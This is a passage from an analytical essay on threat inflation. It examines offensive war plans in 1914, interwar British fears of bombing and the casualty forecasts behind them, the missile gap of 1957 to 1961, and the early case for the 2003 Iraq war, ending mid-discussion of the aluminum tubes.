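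In Russia, one group of generals wanted to attack Germany and another wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. Both groups had powerful political allies, and no civilian had the authority to choose between them. Russia adopted both plans, though it did not have enough troops for either.

These benefits do not show that the officers were insincere, since people can come to believe what suits them. There is better evidence of threat inflation elsewhere in the German elite. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, Jagow's predecessor, admitted in 1910 that neither France nor Britain wanted war and that there would be none unless Germany created it, yet the public heard that Germany was in danger. Van Evera adds that public alarm then limited the government, and that some of its members felt public opinion was pushing them into recklessness and that they could no longer control it.

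### Timetables and decisions in July 1914

On July 28, 1914, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and Russia's civilian leaders announced that they would mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone. Their generals told them that no plan for this existed and that improvising one would disrupt the railway timetables and prevent a later mobilization against Germany. The civilians had to choose between retreat and full mobilization, and they chose the latter on July 30. Van Evera suspects that the generals exaggerated the difficulty, and that they had never prepared a partial plan because civilians might have used it.

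In Germany, mobilizing meant attacking. The army invaded Luxembourg on August 1, 1914, the day Germany ordered full mobilization. When the Kaiser asked whether the army could go east instead, Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, did not know that German mobilization meant war, so he did not see how urgent it was to restrain Russia.

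German civilians had given up control of these decisions years earlier. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow deferred to Schlieffen as soon as he learned of the plan to violate Belgian neutrality. Jagow later questioned the plan but dropped the matter after a memorandum from Moltke. In securitization theory, these civilians were the enabling audience, the people whose consent the army needed. Snyder says they could have intervened but found the prospect of quick victory attractive. By the time of the crisis, rejecting the plan would have left Germany without one.

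The timetables alone do not explain the war. Van Evera finds that Germany apparently decided to attack after learning of Russia's partial mobilization but before learning of the full one. A workable Russian plan for partial mobilization might therefore have made no difference.

### Did alliances require attack?

Sagan argues that governments had good political reasons for offensive plans. Russia had to threaten Austria-Hungary to protect Serbia, France had to threaten Germany to protect Russia, and Germany had to threaten Russia to protect Austria-Hungary. A country that only defended its own border could not protect its allies, as happened with France and its Eastern European allies in 1938 and 1939. Sagan also thinks that Snyder and Van Evera exaggerate how hopeless the offensives were, since the Germans came close to capturing Paris.

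His explanation fits Russia best. Russian planners knew that Germany would send most of its army against France, so they had both an opportunity to attack and an ally to rescue. It fits Germany less well, because the Schlieffen Plan left Austria-Hungary with so little help against Russia that the Austrians objected. France had been Russia's ally since the 1890s but did not adopt an all-out offensive until 1911, so the alliance alone cannot explain the change.

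Van Evera's account also suggests why the alliances were so tight. If a country believes an enemy can crush its ally in weeks, it can't risk waiting or making its support conditional. Sagan accepts that defensive plans would probably have kept the crisis from escalating, but objects that they would have weakened the deterrence on which exposed allies depended.

### Did the generals expect a short war?

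Keir Lieber (2007) challenges the account of what German leaders believed. In *The New History of World War I*, he argues that they provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. He relies partly on evidence that the historian Stig Förster uncovered. The elder Moltke had thought it very unlikely that anyone could repeat his quick victory over France, and Lieber finds similar worries among his successors. They also decided not to invade the Netherlands, because a neutral neighbor would let Germany keep trading by sea during a long war. Some of the officers who best understood how destructive the war might be were among the most eager to start it.

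This evidence seriously weakens the idea that German generals did not understand modern weapons, but it does less to weaken the idea that they thought attack was their best chance. The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014) explains that Germany had to seek a short war because it lacked the economic strength for a long one. A planner who expected to lose a long war might therefore risk everything on the first few weeks. The military writer Friedrich von Bernhardi held that defense was the stronger form of fighting but that attack was far superior in conducting a war as a whole.

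Lieber's evidence is more damaging to the claim that Germany attacked because it feared its enemies would move first. He finds that German leaders were preparing for war before France and Russia mobilized, and that they welcomed news of the mobilizations because it would make Germany look like the victim. Snyder also doubts that any army thought a two-day lead would win the war, since all the armies assembled their troops well back from the border. Van Evera himself says only that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure". The case for preemption is stronger with Russia, whose leaders did fear a surprise attack on France.

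Van Evera concludes that if leaders had understood how strong the defense was, the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have remained minor. He thinks this is true even if Germany wanted to dominate Europe, because belief in easy conquest made that aim look achievable. But if German leaders expected a long and terrible war and chose it anyway, correcting their view of the battlefield might not have stopped them. His narrower claim is more secure. He argues that offensive plans, secrecy and the fear of waiting made the crisis much harder to stop once it had begun.

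It is also unclear how far the lesson extends beyond 1914. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, warn against testing a theory on the case that inspired it. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) examines a much longer record of European wars and finds "decidedly mixed" support for the idea that offensive advantages cause war. Major powers have kept the peace since nuclear weapons arrived, which fits the theory, and states that share a border have fought each other much more often than other states have.

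## "The bomber will always get through," 1932 to 1940

After four years of trench warfare, few people still expected an army to win quickly by attacking. Some writers thought aircraft could win quickly instead, by flying over the trenches to bomb the enemy's cities. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) describes their theory of the "knock-out blow", in which hundreds or thousands of bombers would strike without warning, civilian morale would collapse, and the government would surrender within days or weeks. P. R. C. Groves, a retired brigadier-general, popularized the theory in *The Times* in 1922. In 1932, the leader of Britain's largest party gave Parliament a similar warning.

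### Baldwin's speech

On November 10, 1932, Stanley Baldwin closed a House of Commons debate on a Labour motion for immediate cuts in every country's armaments. He had twice been prime minister, and his Conservatives held most of the seats in Ramsay MacDonald's coalition government. A disarmament conference of 59 nations had opened in Geneva that February.

In the best-known passage of *A Fear for the Future* (1932), Baldwin warns the man in the street that "there is no power on earth that can protect him from being bombed" and that the bomber "will always get through". He argued that bombers could approach a town at 20,000 feet or higher, through up to hundreds of cubic miles of air, some of it cloudy, and that no country could put up enough fighters to have much chance of finding them. He concluded that the only defense was to "kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy".

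Baldwin wanted to abolish the world's air forces, if that was possible, rather than build more bombers. He doubted that a promise not to bomb would survive a war, because a country facing defeat would use whatever weapons it had. Even after abolition, airliners could carry bombs, so he urged the countries with air forces, together with Germany, to study whether they could control civil aviation. Until they had an answer, he would not cut Britain's air force, which was smaller than several others.

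Airminded (2007), a blog on the history of air power, points out that people usually quote the warning and ignore the proposal. The House applauded Baldwin and rejected Labour's motion by 402 votes to 44. In securitization theory's terms, he had named a referent object, European civilization, and a mortal threat to it. His way out was much vaguer, and he admitted that nobody quite knew what "international control" meant.

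### Why people believed it

In 1932 defenders could not detect aircraft much farther away than people could see or hear them. If observers on the coast spotted a bomber 50 miles from London, flying at 150 miles an hour, it would arrive in 20 minutes. In that time someone had to telephone an airfield, and a pilot had to take off, climb to 20,000 feet and find the bomber. Keeping fighters in the air would save the climb, but with two-hour patrols it would take twelve flights a day to keep one fighter up. For a few years, some of the newest bombers could also outrun the fighters meant to catch them. Baldwin's claim was a reasonable description of air defense at the time, but he was wrong to say that the bomber would always get through.

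### How officials forecast the casualties

The public heard Baldwin's warning, but not the government's estimates of how many people would die. Titmuss (1950), in *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the British official history of the Second World War, traces these estimates to 18 German air raids on London in 1917 and 1918. German bombs caused 4,820 casualties in Britain during the First World War, about 16 per ton of bombs, and 1,413 of these people died. In crowded London, the rate was 52 per ton in the 16 night raids and 121 in the two day raids. The Air Staff, the officers who directed the Royal Air Force (RAF), settled on 50 casualties per ton for cities like London and assumed that a third of them would die.

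Officials then multiplied this figure by the weight of bombs they expected, which in 1922 was 75 tons a day. In 1937 the Air Staff raised it to 644 tons a day, after estimating how many bombers Germany would have by 1939 and deducting for attacks on France, bad weather and British defenses. It also allowed for up to 3,500 tons on the first day. The casualty forecasts therefore rose more than eightfold in fifteen years, although nobody had learned much more about what a bomb does to a city. The government had been unwilling to pay for research on high explosives.

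By 1937, according to *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss's next chapter, most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton came from. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated war planning, assumed that 60 days of bombing might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. That total matches 600 tons of bombs a day at 50 casualties per ton. The Home Office's air raid department later used 72 per ton, based on reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona in March 1938.

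Other departments planned around these numbers. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, and it sent local authorities a million burial forms. The head of the London police asked for 17,000 soldiers to prevent panic and control the flight from the capital. A committee of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. The health officials were an audience for the Air Staff's forecast, but they could not check or dispute its figures.

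Titmuss compares the forecasts with the outcome in *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50, later 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities, 1940–41 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Bombs on London | About 9,800 tons in two weeks, at 700 tons a day | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
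| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |

The wave of mental illness did not come either. The Spectator (1950) reported in its review of Titmuss's book that psychiatrists found their consulting rooms empty and that officials had to coax people into leaving the cities.

Threat inflation explains only part of the difference. Planners had feared that Germany would attack London in September 1939, but the attack came a year later, after Britain had built shelters and moved many children away. The forecasts therefore helped to prevent some of the deaths they predicted. But Titmuss thinks technical reasons alone cannot explain such a wide gap in the casualty rate. He also blames uncritical use of evidence from the earlier raids and exaggerated ideas of German strength. The old nationwide rate of 16 casualties per ton, which the Air Staff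 had set aside, was close to what large cities suffered in 1940 and 1941.

The planners also failed to foresee how many people would lose their homes, because they had prepared for mass death and panic. Each ton of bombs did more damage to houses than they had expected, and for every civilian killed, 35 were made homeless, at least for a time.

### A world air force

If no country could defend itself against bombers, one solution was to take them away from every country. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism* (2021) describes plans, many from around the time of the Geneva conference, to give all bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, the international body founded after the First World War. The League would run its own air force and airline, and states would keep only light aircraft. The plans covered airliners because, as the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the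 French Delegation’s Proposals* (1932) explained, fitting weapons to a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one.

Philip Noel Baker, a British scholar and disarmament campaigner, published one of the most detailed plans in 1934. As Holman summarizes it, the League would have about 1,000 aircraft, including fighters but no bombers, costing no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on air forces. Its bases would be in smaller countries such as Sweden, so that no great power could seize them. Noel Baker agreed that national air defense was hopeless, but he expected that under international control the League's fighters would face only converted airliners, which they could catch. Another plan would have created a single company, World Airways, to own every airliner and airfield, with no more than a tenth of its staff from any one country.

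Labour, many Liberals and some Conservatives, including Winston Churchill, supported these plans. Critics doubted that anyone could safely hold so much power. The left-wing journalist H. N. Brailsford feared that the existing League would use an air force to create "a stifling international despotism". Helena Swanwick, a pacifist, warned that a state expecting the League to rule against it might attack first.

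Zaidi argues in his chapter *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021) that the plans reflected British enthusiasm for aviation and pride in the country's air power as well as fear of bombing. In the introduction to the same book, *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, he adds that the plans' advocates were promoting themselves as the experts a new world order would need.

The governments at Geneva never came close to agreement. France wanted security guarantees and an international police force, while Germany wanted military equality. Hansard (1934), the record of Parliament, lists Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States as rejecting international control of civil aviation outside Europe. Britain was hesitant too. Anthony Eden, a British minister, confirmed to Parliament that the government had proposed supervision or control of civil aviation, but not international ownership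 (Hansard, 1935). *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* reports that the Air Ministry opposed a ban on bombing mainly because the RAF used aircraft to police the empire. The Air League, a lobby group, made the same case to every member of Parliament. Noel Baker later blamed such campaigns for defeating air disarmament, though their influence is hard to measure.

Germany left the conference and the League in October 1933, and the conference adjourned the following June. A League monopoly would have required the great powers to give up their own air forces and trust an organization that failed in one crisis after another. In 1941 George Orwell wrote that none of the five great military powers would think of submitting to such a scheme. A limited version of the idea survives in the United Nations Charter, where members are supposed to keep air units ready for joint action under Article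 45, but the UN never formed an air force.

### One claim, several policies

Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) describes a later debate on air policy in which neither side disputed Baldwin's sentence. Baldwin now took it as a reason to match the strongest foreign air force, while Labour took it as proof that armaments were futile. Labour's 1935 manifesto proposed abolishing all national air forces and creating an international air police.

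The Air Staff used the same idea to argue for bombers. If fighters could not stop an attack, the best protection was the threat of a heavier one, and the RAF's 1923 plan for home defense had 35 bomber squadrons and 17 fighter squadrons. As with the belief in the offensive before 1914, each country that armed on this principle gave its neighbors more to fear. Baldwin himself had said that fear was more likely to increase armaments than to prevent war.

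Fear of bombing also strengthened the case for appeasement, the policy of avoiding war by making concessions to Hitler. In September 1938, during the crisis over Czechoslovakia, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had flown back over London imagining a German bomber on the same course. Churchill, a leading opponent of appeasement, later wrote that ministers had to picture "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter" if they quarreled with Germany. Ministers had other reasons for the policy, including an unready army and a public that did not want war, but the forecasts made refusing Hitler look far more dangerous than it was.

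### How the balance changed

Baldwin had assumed that fighters would have to search the sky for bombers. In February 1935 the engineers Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins showed that they could detect a bomber by the radio waves it reflected, the principle of radar. By the start of the war, a chain of about 20 radar stations covered the sea approaches to Britain and could often detect high-flying aircraft 100 miles away. A bomber at 200 miles an hour takes half an hour to fly that distance. The new Hurricane and Spitfire fighters could climb to 20,000 feet in about ten minutes and were faster than the German bombers.

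Radar was useful only as part of a reporting network. The stations looked out to sea, so once a raid crossed the coast, thousands of volunteers in the Observer Corps tracked it by sight and sound. The stations and observers telephoned their reports to control rooms, where staff plotted the raid on a map and directed fighter pilots by radio. Radar estimates of a formation's size could be off by three or four hundred percent, but the controllers mostly needed to know where it was going. Fighters could now wait on the ground until they had a target.

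The government kept this work secret. After Baldwin returned as prime minister in 1935, a member of Parliament asked whether his 1932 claim still held. Hansard's *Air Defence* records his answer that there had been "valuable progress" but that disclosing it would not be in the public interest. Asked whether he had changed his mind, he said the question needed a speech. The secrecy had a good military reason, but it left the public with a claim that the government had grounds to doubt. In December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defense, used an ordinary spending review to shift priority from bombers to fighters, against the Air Staff's wishes.

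From July to October 1940, in the Battle of Britain, the RAF lost about 1,700 aircraft and Germany nearly 2,000. Many German bombers reached their targets, but a defense can succeed without stopping every bomber. If it shoots down 5% of the attackers on each raid, 95 out of 100 get through the first time, but after 20 raids only about 36 of the original 100 are left. Germany could not sustain its losses in daylight, and it failed to win the control of the air it needed for an invasion.

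In September 1940 the Luftwaffe turned increasingly to night bombing. Baldwin's description still fitted these raids, because observers could not see the bombers and most fighter pilots could not find them in the dark. In November a single night's bombing wrecked the center of Coventry and killed more than 500 people. Radar sets small enough to fit inside a fighter began to increase German losses at night in the spring of 1941, shortly before Germany moved most of its bombers east to invade the Soviet Union.

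Later in the war, Allied bombers did to German and Japanese cities much of what Baldwin had feared would happen to British ones. Raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed more than 30,000 people, and one raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed perhaps 100,000. Neither brought the quick surrender that the knock-out blow theory had predicted. In August 1945, a single aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with an atomic bomb. Shooting down 5% of the attackers, or even 95%, would not protect a city from such weapons.

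## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Because no defense could protect a city from nuclear weapons, the United States relied on deterrence, the threat to strike back so hard that nobody would dare to attack. In the 1950s that threat depended mainly on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC). In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach North America, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough of these intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to destroy SAC's bombers on the ground. They called the expected Soviet lead the missile gap. By 1961, however, the United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union.

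### Why the number of missiles mattered

A bomber took many hours to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. An ICBM took about half an hour, and nothing could shoot it down. Suppose Strategic Air Command has 30 bases, and each missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the attacker fires 90 missiles, three at each base, each base has a one-in-eight chance of surviving, and about four would be left. If the attacker has only four missiles, at least 26 bases survive, and their bombers can strike back.

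In November 1957 a panel of outside experts gave President Dwight Eisenhower a secret report, usually called the Gaither report after the panel's first chairman. Eisenhower's advisers had asked for a study of how to protect civilians, but the Security Resources Panel (1957) gave priority to protecting the Strategic Air Command (SAC). The panel warned that by 1959 SAC might be "almost completely vulnerable" to a missile attack, and that the risk would be unacceptable unless the government acted at once. It recommended bombers that could take off within 7 to 22 minutes, more airfields, blast shelters for aircraft, and an initial force of 600 ICBMs instead of 80. The most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years. Air defenses and fallout shelters would cost another $25 billion, when the annual defense budget was $38 billion.

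The report followed the plot that the Copenhagen School describes, with a mortal threat, a deadline and a way out. The panel thought the danger could be remedied, since bombers that took off in time would survive even if nobody could stop the missiles. It also complained that the government had "too few solid facts" about Soviet forces and urged taking risks to get more.

Eisenhower was impressed but not persuaded. The declassified *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records that he warned against both panic and complacency and asked how much the public would pay. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, said that the country would lose its European allies if it built shelters only for Americans. After the meeting, the panel's director privately told Eisenhower how few SAC bombers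 could have taken off in time on a recent day. SAC was therefore vulnerable, even though the forecast of Soviet missiles was wrong.

Albert Wohlstetter brought the argument to a wider audience. He was an analyst at RAND, a research organization that worked mainly for the Air Force. His paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), which *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959, disputed the common belief that a few nuclear weapons were enough to deter anyone. One commentator had written that attacking a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be folly even for an enemy with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter answered that each of those bombers would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. Deterrence depends on the force that would survive an enemy's attack, and that force must still receive orders, reach the enemy's territory, get past the defenses there and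 destroy its targets.

Wohlstetter therefore thought that simply matching Soviet missile numbers was a mistake. The Air Force's supporters drew a different lesson. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article that borrowed his title and argument, called for deterrent strength that was "overwhelming — not marginal".

### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

The forecast behind these fears grew out of an earlier mistake, which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the missile gap. In July 1955 American officers watched 28 Soviet long-range bombers fly over Moscow. Air Force intelligence assumed that at least as many were out of sight, and by 1956 the official forecast was that the Soviets would have 500 bombers within four or five years.

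CIA economists who studied Soviet factories noticed that the tail numbers in photographs of the bombers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory was building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed, and so was producing only half as many. The CIA and the Air Force were still arguing about this when Sputnik was launched. The estimators then dropped the large bomber forecast but, in Kaplan's account, kept the number 500 and applied it to missiles. Kaplan relies largely on interviews for this story, but the dates and numbers are consistent with it.

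The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, secret reports in which the CIA, the State Department and the armed services' intelligence staffs gave a joint view and recorded their disagreements. In November 1957 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it hurried. In December they moved the date up to between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), a file built around a 1968 review by the CIA official Howard Stoertz. The United States planned to have 65 ICBMs in 1961.

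The table shows how many launchers each group expected the Soviet Union to have in mid-1961. Most of the figures come from a history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, CIA analysts whose essay is in the same collection. The August 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
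|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 50 missiles |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |
| **Number later found** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

The August 1960 forecasts for mid-1963 were also too high. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 400 launchers, the Air Force expected 700, and the Army and Navy expected 200. The actual number was 91.

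### Looking for missiles that were not there

American radar and other sensors could follow Soviet missile tests, so analysts knew a good deal about how the missile performed, but they knew very little about how many the Soviet Union was building. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, exploited this uncertainty by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact.

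There were signs that Khrushchev was bluffing. By the summer of 1958 the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs. By April 1960 American analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Parkinson and Potter add that, judging by American experience, a force of 500 missiles might have required up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide.

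Most of the agencies reasoned that the missiles could be in the large parts of the country they had not yet photographed. The Army's intelligence chief disagreed. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, he argued that the failure to find missiles was itself significant evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, although his own forecast was also too high.

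The disagreements closely followed each service's interests. The Air Force operated the bombers and most of the long-range missiles, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for a larger share of the budget. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, and the Navy was developing Polaris, a missile that submarines could carry out of reach of a surprise attack. SAC went further than the rest of the Air Force. Its intelligence officers claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries, so photographs that showed no missiles could not prove them wrong.

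Few people at the CIA took the Army and Navy figures seriously, partly because those services stood to gain from low numbers. Navy intelligence also had a poor record, since its chief had long refused to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. Yet the Army and Navy figures were the closest to the truth.

RAND's analysts did not know that the intelligence services disagreed about how many missiles the Soviets would have. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the estimates to contractors, so the analysts relied on the Air Force's numbers. They thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500, but Army and Navy intelligence expected only 50.

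### Symington, Alsop and Kennedy

Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force, hoped to run for president in 1960. In 1958 his former assistant Thomas Lanphier told him that the CIA was hiding many Soviet missile tests from its own director, Allen Dulles. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM and would profit if the Soviet program looked large. Symington took Lanphier to see Dulles, who ordered an investigation. The investigators found no hidden tests and suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

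Lanphier rightly argued that a country that had carried out six missile tests could not deploy 100 missiles within a year or two, since in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. He inferred that there must have been more tests. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded instead that the forecast was too high.

When officials lowered the forecast, their critics saw a political trick. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, said there was no missile gap, because intelligence analysts now considered what the Soviet Union intended to build and not only what it could build. Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the Senate, asked Dulles why the government had changed the basis for its forecast. Dulles replied that he also had better evidence, but the senators remained skeptical.

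The columnist Joseph Alsop promoted the gap in the press, although Wohlstetter had criticized him for writing that a surprise attack would be "astronomically difficult". Senator John F. Kennedy warned of the gap in 1958 and used it in his 1960 presidential campaign to argue that the Republicans had neglected the country's defenses. Military Wiki reports that Dulles briefed Kennedy and Johnson on the differing estimates in July 1960. The briefing does not show that Kennedy knew the claim was false, because the CIA still expected 150 Soviet launchers in mid-1961, more than twice the 65 missiles the United States had planned in 1957. But Kennedy could have told voters that the intelligence agencies disagreed.

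### What Eisenhower could not say

Eisenhower had two reasons to doubt the gap. He had asked an aide to look into the missing bombers, so he knew how the earlier forecast had failed. He also had photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 and that nobody in Congress knew about. In August 1958, Symington brought him a letter about the supposed hidden tests. Eisenhower could say only that Symington's sources did not know everything that senior officials knew, which sounded like complacency to anyone unaware of the U-2.

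Even without secrecy, the U-2 photographs could not have settled the argument. Disproving the missile gap required photographs of nearly every likely site, and the U-2 had covered only some of them. Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months, partly because of Soviet protests. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and exposed the program, but the claim of a missile gap persisted until after the November election. In January 1961, shortly before leaving office and still without offering proof, Eisenhower told Congress that the bomber gap had been "always a fiction" and that the missile gap was probably the same, as Weapons and Warfare recounts.

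The missile gap only partly fits securitization theory. Its promoters said the country's survival was at stake, and they persuaded many in Congress and the press. But they mostly asked for money, which Congress could grant or refuse through its usual procedures. The clearest departure from ordinary politics was the secrecy about the evidence, which kept voters and most members of Congress from judging the claim. In 2002 and 2003, by contrast, officials used secret evidence to argue for war with Iraq.

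### How satellites ended the gap

Corona, a secret satellite program, returned its first usable film in August 1960. That one mission produced more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, though its images were less sharp.

In January 1961 Kennedy's new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, personally examined the photographs. Gilpatric had strongly believed in the gap, but neither man could find any of the large launchers that the Soviet missile needed. In February McNamara told reporters at a background briefing that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. The resulting headlines embarrassed Kennedy, who said it was too early to judge.

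McNamara was right, but the intelligence agencies were not yet sure. About a week later Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, wrote in a note that survives in the CIA file that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He said he would have preferred to give no numbers, but he felt obliged to give them because ICBMs were the one threat to which the United States had no answer. In June the majority still estimated 50 to 100 launchers.

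Two new sources then settled the question. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Corona photographs from June and July 1961 showed what real launch sites looked like and that many suspected sites were not launch sites. The September estimate that followed, in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers, a "sharp downward revision". It judged that they were a grave threat to some American cities but only a limited one to the bombers. The analysts now believed that Soviet leaders had found their first ICBMs too cumbersome and had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better model. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50.

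Four days later Alsop published the main finding in *The Washington Post*. In October Gilpatric said in a speech that, after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. Like Eisenhower, he did not reveal the satellites, but he was easier to believe because he was contradicting his own party's campaign claims.

### Interests or honest mistakes?

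The historian Christopher Preble, in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004), emphasizes politics and economics. Eisenhower had held down military spending because he feared it would damage the economy. His critics thought the country could afford more, and Kennedy also expected higher spending to produce growth and jobs in places that had lost defense work. The missile gap made the increase look urgent. Lanphier's role, and the match between each service's forecast and its budget, support the view that interests mattered.

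Stoertz's review for the CIA presents the overestimates as an honest mistake. Analysts had little evidence, thought missiles would be very valuable to the Soviet Union, and expected a large and steady buildup. The CIA had an obvious interest in this explanation, but Kent had admitted in early 1961 that the evidence was weak, before anyone knew how wrong the estimates were. The CIA also lowered its forecasts several times, which is hard to explain if it only wanted to inflate the threat.

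Honest error best explains why even the Army and Navy guessed too high. Air Force leaks and the Democrats' campaign better explain why the public heard mostly the highest numbers. The February 1960 estimate described what the Soviet Union would probably build, so the official figures were not simply cautious worst cases. British analysts used much the same evidence but different assumptions, and their ICBM estimates were more accurate. Better assumptions would therefore have improved the American estimates even before the satellites flew.

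### What remained after the correction

After Sputnik the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs, according to Bird and Bird, and the buildup continued after the September estimate, under Kennedy and then Johnson. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 submarines that carried Polaris. The government did set limits, since SAC had wanted 10,000 Minutemen, as the military writer John Gresham notes. Even without a missile gap there was a good case for some of these weapons, because silos and submarines could survive a surprise attack much better than bombers on open airfields, but that case did not require so many of them.

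RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare helped set patterns in the arms race that outlasted the Cold War. During the 1960s the Soviet Union built up its own missile force at great cost, probably in part because of the American lead. American analysts then went from overestimating Soviet forces to underestimating them. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, their forecasts for the later 1960s were generally too low, and they failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the United States.

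## The case for war over Iraqi weapons, 2002 to 2003

The missile gap scare led to higher military spending. A later claim about hidden weapons led the United States, Britain and a few allies to invade Iraq in March 2003. President George W. Bush and his officials had argued that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build a nuclear one. American-led inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no significant stockpiles and no active weapons programs.

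### Why waiting seemed too dangerous

After Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations imposed sanctions and sent inspectors to destroy its weapons programs. For the next decade most American experts thought that these measures, backed by American military power, could contain Saddam. Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that any Iraqi weapons would be "unusable", because Iraq would face destruction if it used them.

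From the summer of 2002, Rice and her colleagues argued the opposite. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann, who had helped to define the offense-defense balance as a cost ratio, analyzes their campaign in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004). By his account, they said that deterrence would fail because Saddam would take almost any risk to kill Americans, or would give his weapons to terrorists. They said that containment would fail because he had kept his programs going despite sanctions and inspections. Bush told the UN in September 2002 that the first time the world could be certain Saddam had a nuclear weapon might be "when, God forbid, he uses one."

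The argument relied on Saddam's character and secrecy, not on a new military technology. But like the claim that AI attack is unstoppable, it implied that ordinary policy could provide no defense. Anyone who accepted it had a reason to support a preventive war (one started to remove a future danger) without waiting for proof.

In October 2002, however, American intelligence agencies judged that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States unprovoked, and the CIA thought it unlikely that he would give weapons to terrorists. Paul Pillar, a former intelligence official quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), points out that the agencies made an exception for an American invasion to overthrow him. If they were right, war would increase the risk that Bush wanted to remove.

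### The aluminum tubes

The agencies did tell Bush that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and their main evidence was an order for aluminum tubes. To make a uranium bomb, a country has to raise the share of the rare isotope uranium-235. One method is to spin uranium gas very fast in thousands of centrifuges. The spinning part, called the rotor, is a thin-walled tube that must be very strong.

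In early 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a strong aluminum alloy. On April 10 it reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program." The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, disagreed the next day. Its analysts thought the tubes were too narrow to make good rotors and saw no sign that Iraq was buying the other parts so many centrifuges would need. Iraqi agents were also haggling over the price with several suppliers, which looked more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret nuclear one.

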